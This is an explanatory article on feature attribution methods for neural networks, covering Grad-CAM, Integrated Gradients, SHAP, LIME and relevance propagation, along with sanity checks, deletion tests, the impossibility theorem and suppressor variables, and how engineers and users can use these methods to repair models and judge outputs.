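# Using feature attribution explanations to guide model repair and to support user trust

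## What a feature attribution is, and the two decisions it is meant to inform

A feature attribution is a set of scores for how much each part of an input contributed to a machine-learning model's output. The parts, called features, might be the pixels of a photograph, the words of a sentence, or the columns of a loan application. Each attribution applies to only one input, so the scores change when the model is given another photograph. For images, people usually draw the scores as colours over the picture and call the result a heatmap or saliency map. Engineers consult attributions when deciding whether to change a model, and end users see them beside an answer when deciding whether to accept it.

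Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, describe a small case in which heatmaps led to a repair. They took VGG-16, an image network pretrained on ImageNet, and trained it further to tell doctors from nurses, using the top 250 image-search results for each. The classifier did well on other images from the same search engine but reached only 82% accuracy at test time. Its heatmaps were brightest over faces and hair, and it was labelling several female doctors as nurses and male nurses as doctors. It had learned a gender stereotype from the training images, in which 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. The team added female doctors and male nurses, kept the number of images per class the same, retrained, and measured 90% on a more balanced test set. The paper doesn't make clear whether both figures come from the same test set, so the size of the gain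 is uncertain. Sorting the mistakes by sex would have exposed the same fault, but the heatmaps gave the team a reason to check for it.

A picture editor might use the unrepaired classifier to caption a single photograph. The classifier labels it "nurse", and the heatmap highlights a woman's face. If she is a nurse, the editor should accept the label, even though an engineer should conclude from the same heatmap that the model needs changing. A heatmap highlighting a stethoscope wouldn't show whether the label is correct either, since doctors and nurses both carry one.

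The engineer wants to know how the model behaves over many inputs, including ones nobody has collected yet, and can inspect the training data, alter images and retrain. The editor has one output to judge, and little to judge it with beyond the picture, the heatmap and some knowledge of hospitals. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) made this distinction early, separating trust in a prediction enough to act on it from trust that a model will behave reasonably once deployed. They offered a single explanation for judging a prediction and a small set of explained inputs for judging a model. An algorithm picks the set to cover the features that matter most often, with little repetition.

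Reliance is whether the user acts on the model's output, which is distinct from the trust the user reports. Overreliance is accepting a wrong output, and underreliance is rejecting a correct one.

### Why a test set can miss the fault

Engineers need heatmaps partly because accuracy on a test set often doesn't expose faults like this one. The person's sex is a shortcut here, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not reliably in use. A model that relies on a shortcut is called a Clever Hans predictor, after the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unrelated cues. Delzer and Bender (2026) explain in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* that test images often carry the same accidental correlations as the training images, so a model that exploits them keeps its high score until deployment. Networks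 also tend to learn simple features, such as a watermark or a background colour, over complex ones when both predict the label.

In the doctor and nurse data, a shortcut that labels every man a doctor and every woman a nurse would be right on 78% of the doctors and 93% of the nurses, or 85.5% overall if the classes are the same size. But it would get every male doctor and female nurse right and every female doctor and male nurse wrong. Across these four groups, its average accuracy would be 50% and its worst group accuracy would be zero.

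Ribeiro and colleagues studied a text classifier that sorted internet forum posts into those about atheism and those about Christianity. Its accuracy was 94.0% on the standard test set but only 57.3%, not far above chance, on separately collected web pages about the same subjects. Explanations of its predictions gave weight to words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. When the team removed many such features by hand, accuracy rose to 69.0% on the web pages but fell to 88.6% on the standard test, so choosing by standard test accuracy would have meant picking the model that did worse on the web pages.

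The same team also ran a planted-fault test, in which researchers build a known fault into a model and see whether an explanation reveals it. They trained a classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, then showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, two of them wrong. Ten of the 27 trusted the model, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After seeing the same images with the important patches highlighted, three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The shift is large, but every student had studied machine learning, and no comparison group took a second look without the highlighting. The experiment also didn't include a sound classifier, so the highlighting may have helped the students recognize a faulty model, or it may only have made them more suspicious of any model.

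### How the methods compute scores

Here f is the output as a single number, such as the score for "nurse", and x₁, x₂ and so on are the features. The simplest attribution is the gradient, ∂f/∂xᵢ, which is the rate at which the output changes as feature i changes and the other features stay fixed. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) justifies it by analogy with linear models, where the size of a pixel's weight is a fair measure of its importance. Very near any one image, a linear function approximates a deep network, even though the network as a whole is far from linear, and the gradient gives that function's weights. The paper makes a saliency map by taking the gradient's absolute values and keeping the largest across the colour channels at each pixel, which requires only one backward pass through the network.

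A gradient describes a model's behavior only near the input, so it can miss a feature that affected the output. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of an output that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x gets no credit, although only x could have changed the output.

Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, compares the input with a baseline x′, a reference input that stands for the absence of any signal (a black image, for instance). It follows the straight line from baseline to input, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies by the distance that each feature travelled:

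IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

The scores then add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 points on the line approximates the integral. Sundararajan and colleagues advise checking that the scores still add up to about f(x) − f(x′) and using more points if they don't.

A model with two features and output f = x₁·x₂ illustrates how much attribution scores depend on the baseline. At the input (2, 3), the output is 6. The gradient for x₁ is x₂ and the gradient for x₂ is x₁, so the gradient scores are (3, 2). Integrated Gradients with the baseline (0, 0) averages each gradient over the points (2α, 3α) on the line from the baseline to the input, then multiplies the average by the change in that feature. The gradient for x₁ is 3α, which averages 1.5, and x₁ changes by 2, so its score is 3. The gradient for x₂ is 2α, which averages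 1, and x₂ changes by 3, so its score is also 3.

If the path starts from (1, 0) instead, the output there is again 0, and the points along the path are (1 + α, 3α). Feature x₁ now changes by only 1, and its average gradient is still 1.5, so it scores 1.5. Feature x₂ changes by 3 with an average gradient of 1.5, so it scores 4.5.

| Method and baseline | x₁ | x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3 | 2 | 5 |
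| Integrated Gradients from (0, 0) | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Integrated Gradients from (1, 0) | 1.5 | 4.5 | 6 |
| Integrated Gradients from (2, 0) | 0 | 6 | 6 |

The model and the input are the same in every row. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, work through the same function at (1, 1) and conclude that each such answer is valid for its own comparison. The last row matters in practice because a feature that equals its baseline value always scores zero. An engineer who uses a black baseline to look for a black watermark will therefore not find it.

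SHAP takes its rule from cooperative game theory, where the Shapley value divides a team's winnings among its members. Reveal the features one at a time, note how much the output changes as each one arrives, and average over every possible order of arrival. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, write this as a sum over all sets S of the other features:

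φᵢ = Σ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! × (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S))

Here d is the number of features, v(S) is the expected output when only the features in S are known, and the fraction is the share of orderings in which the features before i are exactly those in S. In the product example with baseline (0, 0), adding the first feature leaves the output at 0 and adding the second raises it to 6, whichever order they are added in, so each feature's average contribution is 3.

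Lundberg and Lee proved that, once v is fixed, only one set of additive scores meets three conditions together: the scores sum to the output, missing features get zero, and a feature's score never falls when a change to the model increases its contribution. The scores still depend on how v handles missing features. The usual shortcut is to fill them in from other examples as though all features were independent, which can produce unrealistic cases, such as a six-year-old with a mortgage. The alternative is to average only over cases consistent with the known features. Sarpong and Commey note that the two approaches agree only when the features are independent. SHAP and Integrated Gradients can also disagree when they use the same baseline. If the output is the smaller of x₁ and x₂, the input is (1, 3) and the baseline is (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x₁, while the Shapley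 rule splits it evenly. Sundararajan and colleagues, who devised the example, acknowledge that preferring either answer is "somewhat subjective".

LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, uses only the model's inputs and outputs. It turns off random parts of the input, records the outputs, and fits a simple linear model to them, giving more weight to variants that resemble the original. The linear model's coefficients are the attribution scores. For images, the parts are superpixels, patches of similar neighbouring pixels, which LIME greys out; for text, they are words. LIME cannot express a reason that has no location in the input. For example, if a model labels photographs "retro" because they are sepia, no patch is responsible. Lundberg and Lee later showed that the same kind of regression yields Shapley values with a particular choice of weights, a version called Kernel SHAP. LIME's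 own weights do not yield Shapley values.

Grad-CAM, which produced the doctor and nurse heatmaps, works on convolutional networks. The layers of such a network produce feature maps, small grids that record where in the image each learned pattern turned up. Grad-CAM takes the last of these layers, averages the gradient of the class score over each feature map Aₖ to get a weight αₖ, and adds the maps together:

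L = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAₖ)

ReLU sets negative values to zero, which removes evidence against the class. For VGG-16, the result is a 14-by-14 grid enlarged to cover the photograph. The grid is fine enough to locate a head but separates hair from face poorly.

Layer-wise Relevance Propagation starts from the output score and hands it back through the network, layer by layer, keeping the total constant. In the basic rule of Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, each neuron k divides its relevance Rₖ among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what each one sent (its activation aᵢ times the connection weight wᵢₖ):

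Rᵢ←ₖ = Rₖ × aᵢwᵢₖ / Σₕ aₕwₕₖ

A neuron with relevance 1 and two inputs contributing 3 and −1 passes back 1.5 and −0.5. The rule fails when the contributions sum to zero, and practitioners use several variants to avoid this. Bach and colleagues defined the method as a set of constraints that many algorithms can satisfy. Sundararajan and colleagues object that the method's scores can differ between two networks that give identical outputs on every input.

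The practical requirements differ a good deal, and they often decide the choice before any theory does.

| Method | Access it needs | Reference for "absent" | Work for one input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Gradients | None | One backward pass |
| Integrated Gradients | Gradients | One baseline input | Usually 20 to 300 gradient evaluations |
| Kernel SHAP | Outputs only | Usually a set of reference inputs | Many queries; an exact answer takes 2 to the power d |
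| LIME | Outputs only | A filler, such as grey patches | Thousands of queries (5,000 to 15,000 in the original tests) |
| Grad-CAM | Gradients and feature maps of a convolutional layer | None | One forward and a partial backward pass |
| Layer-wise Relevance Propagation | Weights and activations of every layer | Zero, in effect | One backward pass with special rules |

Tables of data are the easy case, because each column is a feature and already has a name. For a linear model with independent columns, a column's SHAP score is its weight times the difference between its value and the column's average. Many models for tables are collections of decision trees, which have no useful gradients, so Grad-CAM can't be applied to them. TreeSHAP, a variant of SHAP, uses the tree structure to compute exact Shapley values without trying every subset of features.

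Text needs an extra step because a language network turns each word into a list of numbers. Gradient methods score every number in the list, and adding those scores gives one score per word. For the baseline, Sundararajan and colleagues use a list of zeros, which corresponds to no word but works well in their experience. *What is relevant in a text document?* applies Layer-wise Relevance Propagation to documents and also scores each word, with positive scores for words that favour a category and negative scores for words that count against it. Such scores can also expose shortcuts. In a model that sorted questions by the type of answer required, Sundararajan and colleagues found sensible triggers, such as "how many" for a number, but also found that the name "charles" pushed the model towards the yes-or-no category.

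### Faithfulness and plausibility

All of this is useful to an engineer only if the scores are faithful. Faithfulness, which some papers call correctness or fidelity, is how well an attribution reflects what the model's output depends on. Plausibility is how well the attribution matches what a person expects to see highlighted, and so how convincing that person finds it. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) calls for keeping the two separate and suggests that an explanation that is plausible but not faithful "may be the worst-case scenario".

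The doctor and nurse heatmaps were valuable because they were implausible, since nobody wants a classifier of professions to depend on hair. If the method had highlighted the white coats while the model still relied on faces, the engineers would have seen what they hoped to see and left the model alone. Users face a different risk, which is being persuaded to trust a wrong answer. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines plausibility as the power to convince someone of the model's prediction, whether or not the prediction is correct, and treats pursuing it as an ethical issue. A highlight that makes right and wrong answers equally convincing doesn't help a picture editor tell them apart.

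Faithfulness is much harder to establish than plausibility, which researchers can measure by asking people. When a heatmap looks wrong, either the model or the attribution method may be at fault. Sundararajan and colleagues reported that every experimental test they could think of failed to separate the two, so they chose their method using axioms, including completeness. Researchers have since built many tests, but each rests on its own assumptions, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis largely about measuring faithfulness, still describes it as "an open validation problem".

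The axioms do not guarantee that a feature's score shows how the output would change if the feature changed. For example, if a model has one feature x, output f(x) = 4x − x², and baseline 0, any complete method must give x the score f(x) − f(0). At x = 3 the score is +3, but the slope is −2, so raising x lowers the output. At x = 4 the score is 0 and the slope is −4. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this result for methods that are both complete and linear, where linear means that when features do not interact, each one's score is what it would be on its own. SHAP and Integrated Gradients both qualify. For models as flexible as ordinary neural networks, a person who has only these scores cannot be sure of doing better than random guessing at whether the output rises or falls with a feature near the input,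 or whether it responds to the feature at all.

That is a worst-case result over all such models. Because the models people actually train might behave better, the team also tested eight standard datasets of tables and images, and found failures there too. In the example above, the plain gradient gets the direction right, at least for very small changes, despite its trouble with flat regions. The team recommends first deciding exactly what question to ask about the model and then, where possible, answering it by querying the model repeatedly. An engineer who suspects that the model relies on hair can edit the hair in a few hundred photographs and count how often the label changes, but the picture editor, with one photograph and a deadline, usually can't.

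## Choosing an attribution method and testing it against the model

Before editing the hair in a few hundred photographs, an engineer can run a quicker check of whether the heatmap over the hair depends on the classifier at all. Hair, faces and collars have strong edges, so an edge detector would highlight them without using any classifier.

### Randomizing the weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed replacing a trained network's weights with random ones and computing the heatmap again. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so if a method produces much the same heatmap for both networks, that heatmap can't show what the trained network learned. They randomized the layers one after another, from the output back to the input, and compared heatmaps at every step. In a second test, they shuffled the training labels, trained a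 network until it had memorized more than 95% of them, and compared its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

The heatmaps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed a great deal under both tests. Guided Backprop, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values as it works back through the network, produced almost the same heatmap however many layers the team randomized. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Guided Backprop by Grad-CAM, did too. Both methods' heatmaps look much like the output of an edge detector.

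After the team randomized several blocks of layers, the Integrated Gradients heatmap still showed the outline of a bird, but the positive and negative scores were scrambled, and the rank correlation between signed scores and the originals fell to about zero. The outline survives because the method multiplies each average gradient by the difference between the input and the baseline, so the input image remains visible whatever the weights are. An engineer who plots only absolute values could easily mistake the heatmap of a randomized network for that of a working one.

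Adebayo and colleagues concluded that methods that fail their sanity checks are unfit for debugging. Several later papers accept the principle but dispute what a failure proves. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that in a picture of one centred object, a random network may respond to the object because the picture contains nothing else. The trained network responds to it too, so the heatmaps match even if the method is sound. They built tasks in which the two networks should respond to different parts of the image, such as paired pictures of an espresso and a baboon in which only the espresso determines the label. Both the plain gradient and Guided Backprop highlighted only the espresso for the trained network and both halves for an untrained one. Guided Backprop therefore passes on these tasks, though the evidence consists of example heatmaps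 on small, artificial problems.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found a more awkward problem, which is that pure noise passes. A common way to compare two heatmaps A and B is the structural similarity index, which contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

Here σ_AB is the covariance of the two heatmaps within a patch, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. Two unrelated noise patterns have zero covariance, so the factor is close to zero and the index indicates a large change. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, which may partly explain their good results.

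They also showed that a faithful heatmap should sometimes change little when a model's weights are randomized. If a network's lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, no choice of weights in the upper layers can make the lake affect the output, so a faithful method will mark it as irrelevant before and after those layers are randomized. When they randomized only the upper layers of VGG-16, lakes, grass and skin stayed irrelevant, as this argument predicts. In ResNet-34, whose skip connections carry signals around each layer, randomizing a single layer left the class scores strongly correlated with the originals. Because the model had barely changed, there was little reason to expect a different heatmap.

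Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to fix the test in two ways. One version averages each heatmap over 50 slightly perturbed copies of the input before comparing, which removes much of the noise. With this change, gradient methods did noticeably worse, and the largest gap between methods on VGG-16 shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34. The other version replaces the similarity measure with the relative rise in the heatmap's entropy after the whole network is randomized, on the reasoning that a randomized network should produce a disordered heatmap. None of the ten methods was consistently best across four combinations of network and dataset.

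Researchers still run the original test, but the result can depend on how they measure similarity. In *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), randomizing the weights of the last three layers of VGG-16 left heatmaps from a variant of Layer-wise Relevance Propagation almost unchanged by two similarity measures (about 0.99 and 1.00), but the structural similarity index was 0.45 to 0.56. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) reports a heatmap whose cosine similarity to the original stayed at 0.963, while the overlap between the top tenth of patches fell to 0.109, about what chance would give. Smooth, all-positive heatmaps tend to have high cosine similarity whatever they highlight. *Playing the network backward* (2026) keeps the test but omits the structural similarity index because of the objections by Binder and colleagues.

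An engineer using the test should therefore randomize every layer, keep the signs of the attribution scores, compare which regions score highest, and include a noise heatmap as a control. Passing the test shows only that the scores change with the model's weights. If a method fails, the engineer has reason to examine it further, preferably on images that contain more than one object.

Comparing the same network's heatmaps for different classes takes even less work. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (Kavak and Wachinger, 2026) compared heatmaps for the correct class with heatmaps for a random other class, on a scale where 1 means identical. Guided Backprop scored 0.98 and Integrated Gradients 0.61. Guided Backprop's brightest pixel still landed on the object in 84% of images, so it finds objects well. But because its heatmaps barely change with the class, they give almost no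 information about why a network chose one class over another, such as "nurse" over "doctor".

### Deleting and inserting pixels

Deletion and insertion curves show whether the highlighted pixels affect the output. In a deletion test, the engineer replaces pixels with a neutral value, starting with the highest-scoring, and plots the class probability as more of the picture disappears. With a good attribution, the probability falls steeply early on, so the area under the curve is small. An insertion test starts with every pixel at the neutral value and restores the highest-scoring pixels first, so a large area is better.

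These tests can contradict the randomization test. Binder and colleagues covered highlighted patches with blurred copies of the same region. They found that Guided Backprop and several variants of Layer-wise Relevance Propagation, which do worse on the randomization test, clearly beat the gradient and Integrated Gradients. This may be partly because a photograph usually has one main subject. Covering that subject lowers the probability of the correct class even if the method found it by tracing outlines.

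The result also depends on what replaces the removed pixels, even for a linear model. For example, f = 3x₁ + x₂ outputs 8 at the input (1, 5). The gradient scores are (3, 1), so a deletion test removes x₁ first. Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline gives scores of (3, 5), so the test removes x₂ first.

| Replacement | Output as x₁, then x₂ goes | Output as x₂, then x₁ goes | Method with the steeper fall |
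|---|---|---|---|
| Set the feature to 0 | 8, 5, 0 | 8, 3, 0 | Integrated Gradients |
| Lower the feature by 1 | 8, 5, 4 | 8, 7, 4 | Gradient |

Neither method changes between the rows, and both describe the model correctly. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, prove general results of this kind for linear models. Replacing features with zeros makes Integrated Gradients and several related methods optimal, while adding uniform noise favours the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. They then tested more than 15 methods on an ImageNet network, using over 2,000 images, and the deletion ranking also changed with the replacement value. Someone promoting a method could therefore choose a replacement that improves its ranking.

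Replacing pixels also creates pictures unlike anything in the training data. If a flat grey patch covers a nurse's head, the classifier's confidence might fall because the picture is strange rather than because the classifier needed the face. Picard and colleagues, who credit this objection to Hooker and colleagues, report measurements suggesting that the problem affects insertion more than deletion. Insertion gave steadier rankings, but 80% of its score came from pictures far from the normal range, while the same share of deletion's score came from fairly normal ones. Insertion may therefore give the best scores to attribution methods that most quickly make an abnormal picture look normal.

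None of the tested replacements for parts of an image both removed the information there and kept the image natural. With most of them, the network confidently predicted a class even when the replacement filled the whole image, so the replacement wasn't neutral. The proposed alternative is to generate a replacement image that leaves the network's second-to-last layer at zero. This improves the trade-off between removing information and keeping the image natural, but ties the test to one network.

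This matters when reading some published comparisons. *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier* (2025) reported a lower average insertion score for SHAP than for a random ordering. This is limited evidence against SHAP, because the test filled missing features with random numbers and the paper was introducing a competing method. A random ordering is still a useful control, since there is little reason to use a method that can't beat it under several ways of filling in missing features.

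Similar caution applies to the largest comparison here, in which Kavak and Wachinger ran 15 methods on three image datasets and two networks. With its usual black baseline, Integrated Gradients had an average deletion area of 0.26 and an insertion area of 0.28. Averaging it over 16 random-noise baselines improved these to 0.09 and 0.46. This noisy version, which Kavak and Wachinger proposed, ranked first on seven of nine measures. But their test replaced deleted pixels with the average colour of the training images, which is closer to noise centred on mid-grey than to black. Picard and colleagues' result gives a reason to suspect that this helped the noisy version.

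Kavak and Wachinger's work on paths is easier to accept. Several recent methods use an image generator to draw a curved path from baseline to input, which is meant to avoid unnatural images along the way. Kavak and Wachinger straightened those paths while keeping the same endpoints. For one generator, the straight path won 33 of 48 comparisons and lost three. For the other, it won 10 and lost 13. An engineer can reasonably skip the generator and try several baselines instead, especially if the suspected feature is dark.

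*Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) points out that a high insertion score, even a perfect one, shows only that the restored pixels are enough to produce the answer. The network may reach that answer through different internal computations from the ones it used on the whole picture.

### Removing features and retraining

Retraining deals with the problem of unnatural inputs. The engineer computes attributions for the whole dataset, blanks out the highest-scoring pixels in every image, trains a new model on the blanked images and measures its accuracy. The new model's training data includes grey patches, so a drop in accuracy can't be due to the patches being unfamiliar. If accuracy falls further than after blanking random pixels, the attribution method found pixels that carry information about the label.

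Retraining after deleting features tests a different model from the one the engineer wanted to understand. Suppose two columns of a table are identical and the original model uses only x₁. A faithful method attributes the prediction entirely to x₁. After the engineer deletes that column, the new model learns from x₂ and performs just as well, so the faithful method appears to have found nothing. Similarly, in the doctor and nurse data, a new classifier could infer a person's sex from the hair after the engineer removes the face.

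The test can also overrate a method. A method that highlights informative pixels the original model never used will cause a large drop and score well. The shape of the blanked area can also reveal the class, because a grey patch in the shape of a nurse's cap is nearly as good a clue as the cap. And each method requires retraining for each fraction of pixels removed, which takes a lot of compute for a large model.

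Retraining suits questions about data, such as whether a column is worth collecting, but it is a poor test of whether an attribution describes a particular trained model.

### When methods disagree

No single test settles the choice of method, and an engineer who runs several to see whether they agree will often find that they don't. Sarpong and Commey summarize a study by Krishna and colleagues that compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. Krishna and colleagues also reported that practitioners often settled such conflicts with ad hoc rules of thumb, which makes it possible to pick the most convenient explanation.

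Some disagreement between attribution methods is harmless. The gradient and Integrated Gradients gave different scores for the product x₁·x₂ because they measure different quantities, and an average of the two scores would not measure either quantity.

Agreement between methods can also mislead, since many methods are closely related. Adebayo and colleagues note that, in a common type of network without constant terms, one version of Layer-wise Relevance Propagation gives exactly the same scores as multiplying the gradient by the input, so an engineer who runs both has only one piece of evidence. Agreement between any two complete methods on a model with a single feature also adds no evidence, because completeness alone determines the score.

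Disagreement between attribution methods is most useful when it leads to an experiment. If one method highlights the hair in an image and another the white coat, the engineer can alter each in turn and see how the model's output changes. This shows what the model responds to, which a vote among the methods could not do.

### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues prove a theorem that limits what a user can infer from complete and linear attribution scores. Sarpong and Commey describe the theorem as showing that no method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements at once, but SHAP and Integrated Gradients are both complete and linear.

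Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user as someone carrying out a statistical test. There are two hypotheses about the model near a given input, for instance that the output is flat in feature j and that it varies with feature j. The user sees only the attribution scores and must decide whether to reject the first hypothesis. Specificity is the probability of correctly keeping it when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of correctly rejecting it when the alternative is true, each taken for the least favourable model. For a rich enough class of models, every such test obeys

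specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A user who ignores the scores and rejects at random with probability p has sensitivity p and specificity 1 − p, which is exactly this limit. Using the scores therefore doesn't guarantee better results than random guessing.

The proof builds pairs of models that behave differently near the input but receive the same score. One such pair has a single feature, with the input at x = 1 and the baseline at x = 0. Both models are linear between the listed points.

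| Model | f(0) | f(0.9) | f(1) | f(1.1) | Score, f(1) − f(0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Steep near the input | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

Completeness forces both models' scores to zero. A user who sees only that score can't tell the models apart, so any rule that flags the steep model with probability p also wrongly flags the flat one with probability p. Lowering f(0) to −3 in both models would raise both scores to 5 without changing either model near the input. With many features, linearity lets the proof handle each one separately. The argument applies to ordinary neural networks because they can represent bent lines like these. It also requires the baseline to lie outside the neighbourhood of the input at least some of the time, which it nearly always does in practice.

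The team criticizes a common way of reading the scores. For example, researchers in one clinical-trial study took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the measured benefit to patients. The flat and steep models show why that conclusion doesn't follow.

#### A case with no trickery in it

The models in the proof are contrived, but the problem also appears in simple curves. Take f(x) = ax² − x at x = 1, with a baseline that is equally likely to be +0.8 or −0.8. The output at the input is a − 1. Over the two baseline points, x averages zero and x² averages 0.64, so the average output is 0.64a. Completeness gives the score

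(a − 1) − 0.64a = 0.36a − 1

The slope at x = 1 is 2a − 1.

| a | Score | Slope at x = 1 | Same sign? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1 | Yes |
| 1 | −0.64 | 1 | No |
| 2 | −0.28 | 3 | No |
| 3 | 0.08 | 5 | Yes |

At a = 1, it is wrong to read the negative score as meaning that raising x lowers the output. The score does correctly show that the output at the input, 0, is below its baseline average of 0.64. The score's sign conflicts with the effect of raising x whenever a lies between 0.5 and about 2.78, which happens about 31% of the time if a follows a standard normal distribution. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this rate lies between 25% and 50% for a family of such curves, so the failure is not limited to rare worst cases.

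#### What happened with trained networks

The experiments used five tabular datasets (on wine, credit approval, chess, bacterial proteins and the age of abalone) and three sets of small images. For each dataset, the team trained ten networks from different random starts and computed attributions for 20 test examples per network. To measure a network's true behavior, they moved one feature up and down by as much as 10% of its range and recorded the output. They then tested whether the attributions could predict whether raising the feature would help more than lowering it, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature.

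SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as random guessing in almost every test. On tabular data, the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better, probably because both questions concern small neighbourhoods, which these methods examine directly. On images, every method did about as well as guessing.

The image result is less discouraging than it sounds, because each feature was a single pixel and the team sampled only ten pixels at a time. Engineers use heatmaps to look for bright regions, such as a head or a watermark. The theorem extends to groups of features, so it offers no guarantee for regions either, but this experiment didn't measure how well heatmaps identify them. Planted-fault tests are more relevant to finding regions.

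#### Where the theorem stops

If the model is linear, the scores recover its behavior exactly. For a small enough change to one feature, using the gradient to answer the sensitivity question also gives a specificity and sensitivity of 1. How small the change must be depends on how sharply the model curves, which can't be determined from the gradient.

For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend querying the model. To find out whether the output responds to a feature within a distance δ, the user picks n random values in that range and runs the model on each. If the output can't change faster than L per unit, and a response of size ε is what counts, then this procedure never raises a false alarm and has

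sensitivity = 1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, the bracket is 0.6. Five queries detect a response at least 92% of the time, and ten do so more than 99% of the time.

The number of queries needed rises steeply when features can vary independently. For ten pixels and the same sizes of change, the team estimates that a sensitivity above 90% takes roughly 20,000 queries. Engineers also rarely know L for a deep network. An engineer who suspects something specific, such as a watermark, needs far fewer queries, because editing the watermark out of a picture changes all its pixels together. This test doesn't cover every other possible change to those pixels, but that hardly matters in this case.

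### Suppressor variables

Even a correct explanation of the model can mislead someone who wants to learn about the label. Suppose one microphone records a voice and a machine's hum, and a second microphone records only the hum. The best way to recover the voice is to subtract the second recording from the first. In symbols, x₁ = signal + noise, x₂ = noise, and the best model is f = x₁ − x₂. Statisticians call x₂ a suppressor variable because it cancels something unwanted in another feature.

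Suppose a model outputs x₁ − x₂, where x₁ is a signal plus noise and x₂ is the noise alone. If the signal is 2 and the noise is 3, then x₁ = 5, x₂ = 3 and the output is 2. The gradient is (1, −1), and both SHAP and Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline give (5, −3). All three methods therefore give x₂ a substantial score, even though the noise alone can't be used to predict the signal.

One view is that this is an error. A scientist looking for features that carry information about the label, or a doctor asking which measurement indicates disease, would take the −3 to mean that x₂ is evidence against a high value, which is false because signal and noise are independent.

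The score is faithful by the definition used here, because the model depends on x₂. Setting x₂ to zero raises the output from 2 to 5. The scientist's mistake was to use an attribution to answer a question about the data.

SHAP can instead average only over cases consistent with the known features, which makes the suppressor's score much smaller but still not zero. If signal and noise have the same distribution with mean zero, the expected output given only x₁ = 5 is 2.5, since half of x₁ is signal on average. The expected output is 0 given only x₂, and the output is 2 given both. Averaging over the two orders in which the features can be added gives x₁ a score of 2.25 and x₂, the suppressor, a score of −0.25.

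Mistaking a suppressor for a shortcut can lead to a repair that makes the model worse. A model that reads X-rays might use an empty corner of the film to correct for exposure. A heatmap would highlight the corner, which would look like a shortcut, but forcing the model to ignore it would reduce the model's accuracy. In the example with equal variances, the best linear model without x₂ is x₁/2, which leaves half of the signal's variance unexplained, while x₁ − x₂ leaves none. An engineer could tell the two cases apart by checking whether the corner predicts the disease by itself, because a pure suppressor, unlike a shortcut, doesn't predict the label on its own.

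### Matching the method to the question

Several common questions call for something other than an attribution.

| Question | Where to start | How to check the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Does the output respond to a tiny change in this feature? | Gradient | Make the change and run the model again |
| Why does this output differ from that of a particular reference case? | Integrated Gradients or SHAP, with that case as the baseline | Confirm the total, then try other sensible references |
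| Which part of the picture might the model be relying on? | Grad-CAM, or LIME if only outputs are available | Edit the region in many pictures, in more than one way |
| Why this class and not that one? | Scores for the difference between the two class outputs | Swap the classes and see whether the heatmap changes |
| Should someone raise or lower this value to get a better result? | Direct queries | Test changes of the size the person could actually make |
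| Does this feature carry information about the label? | The data, not an attribution | Test the feature alone, then train with and without it |

The third row covers the engineer's question about the doctor and nurse classifier. Grad-CAM is a reasonable start because its heatmaps change when the model's weights change. Randomizing the weights and swapping the class would take little extra work. A deletion curve would add little once the engineer can edit the hair directly. If nobody suspects a particular feature yet, a heatmap can suggest candidates to edit.

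The choice of baseline matters more with a credit model. If an applicant asks why the bank refused her but approved her neighbour, the baseline should be the neighbour, because comparing her with the average applicant doesn't explain why the two decisions differed. If she asks what to change, neither set of SHAP scores reliably shows her, so the bank should run the model on the changes she could make.

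## Searching for a fault with heatmaps

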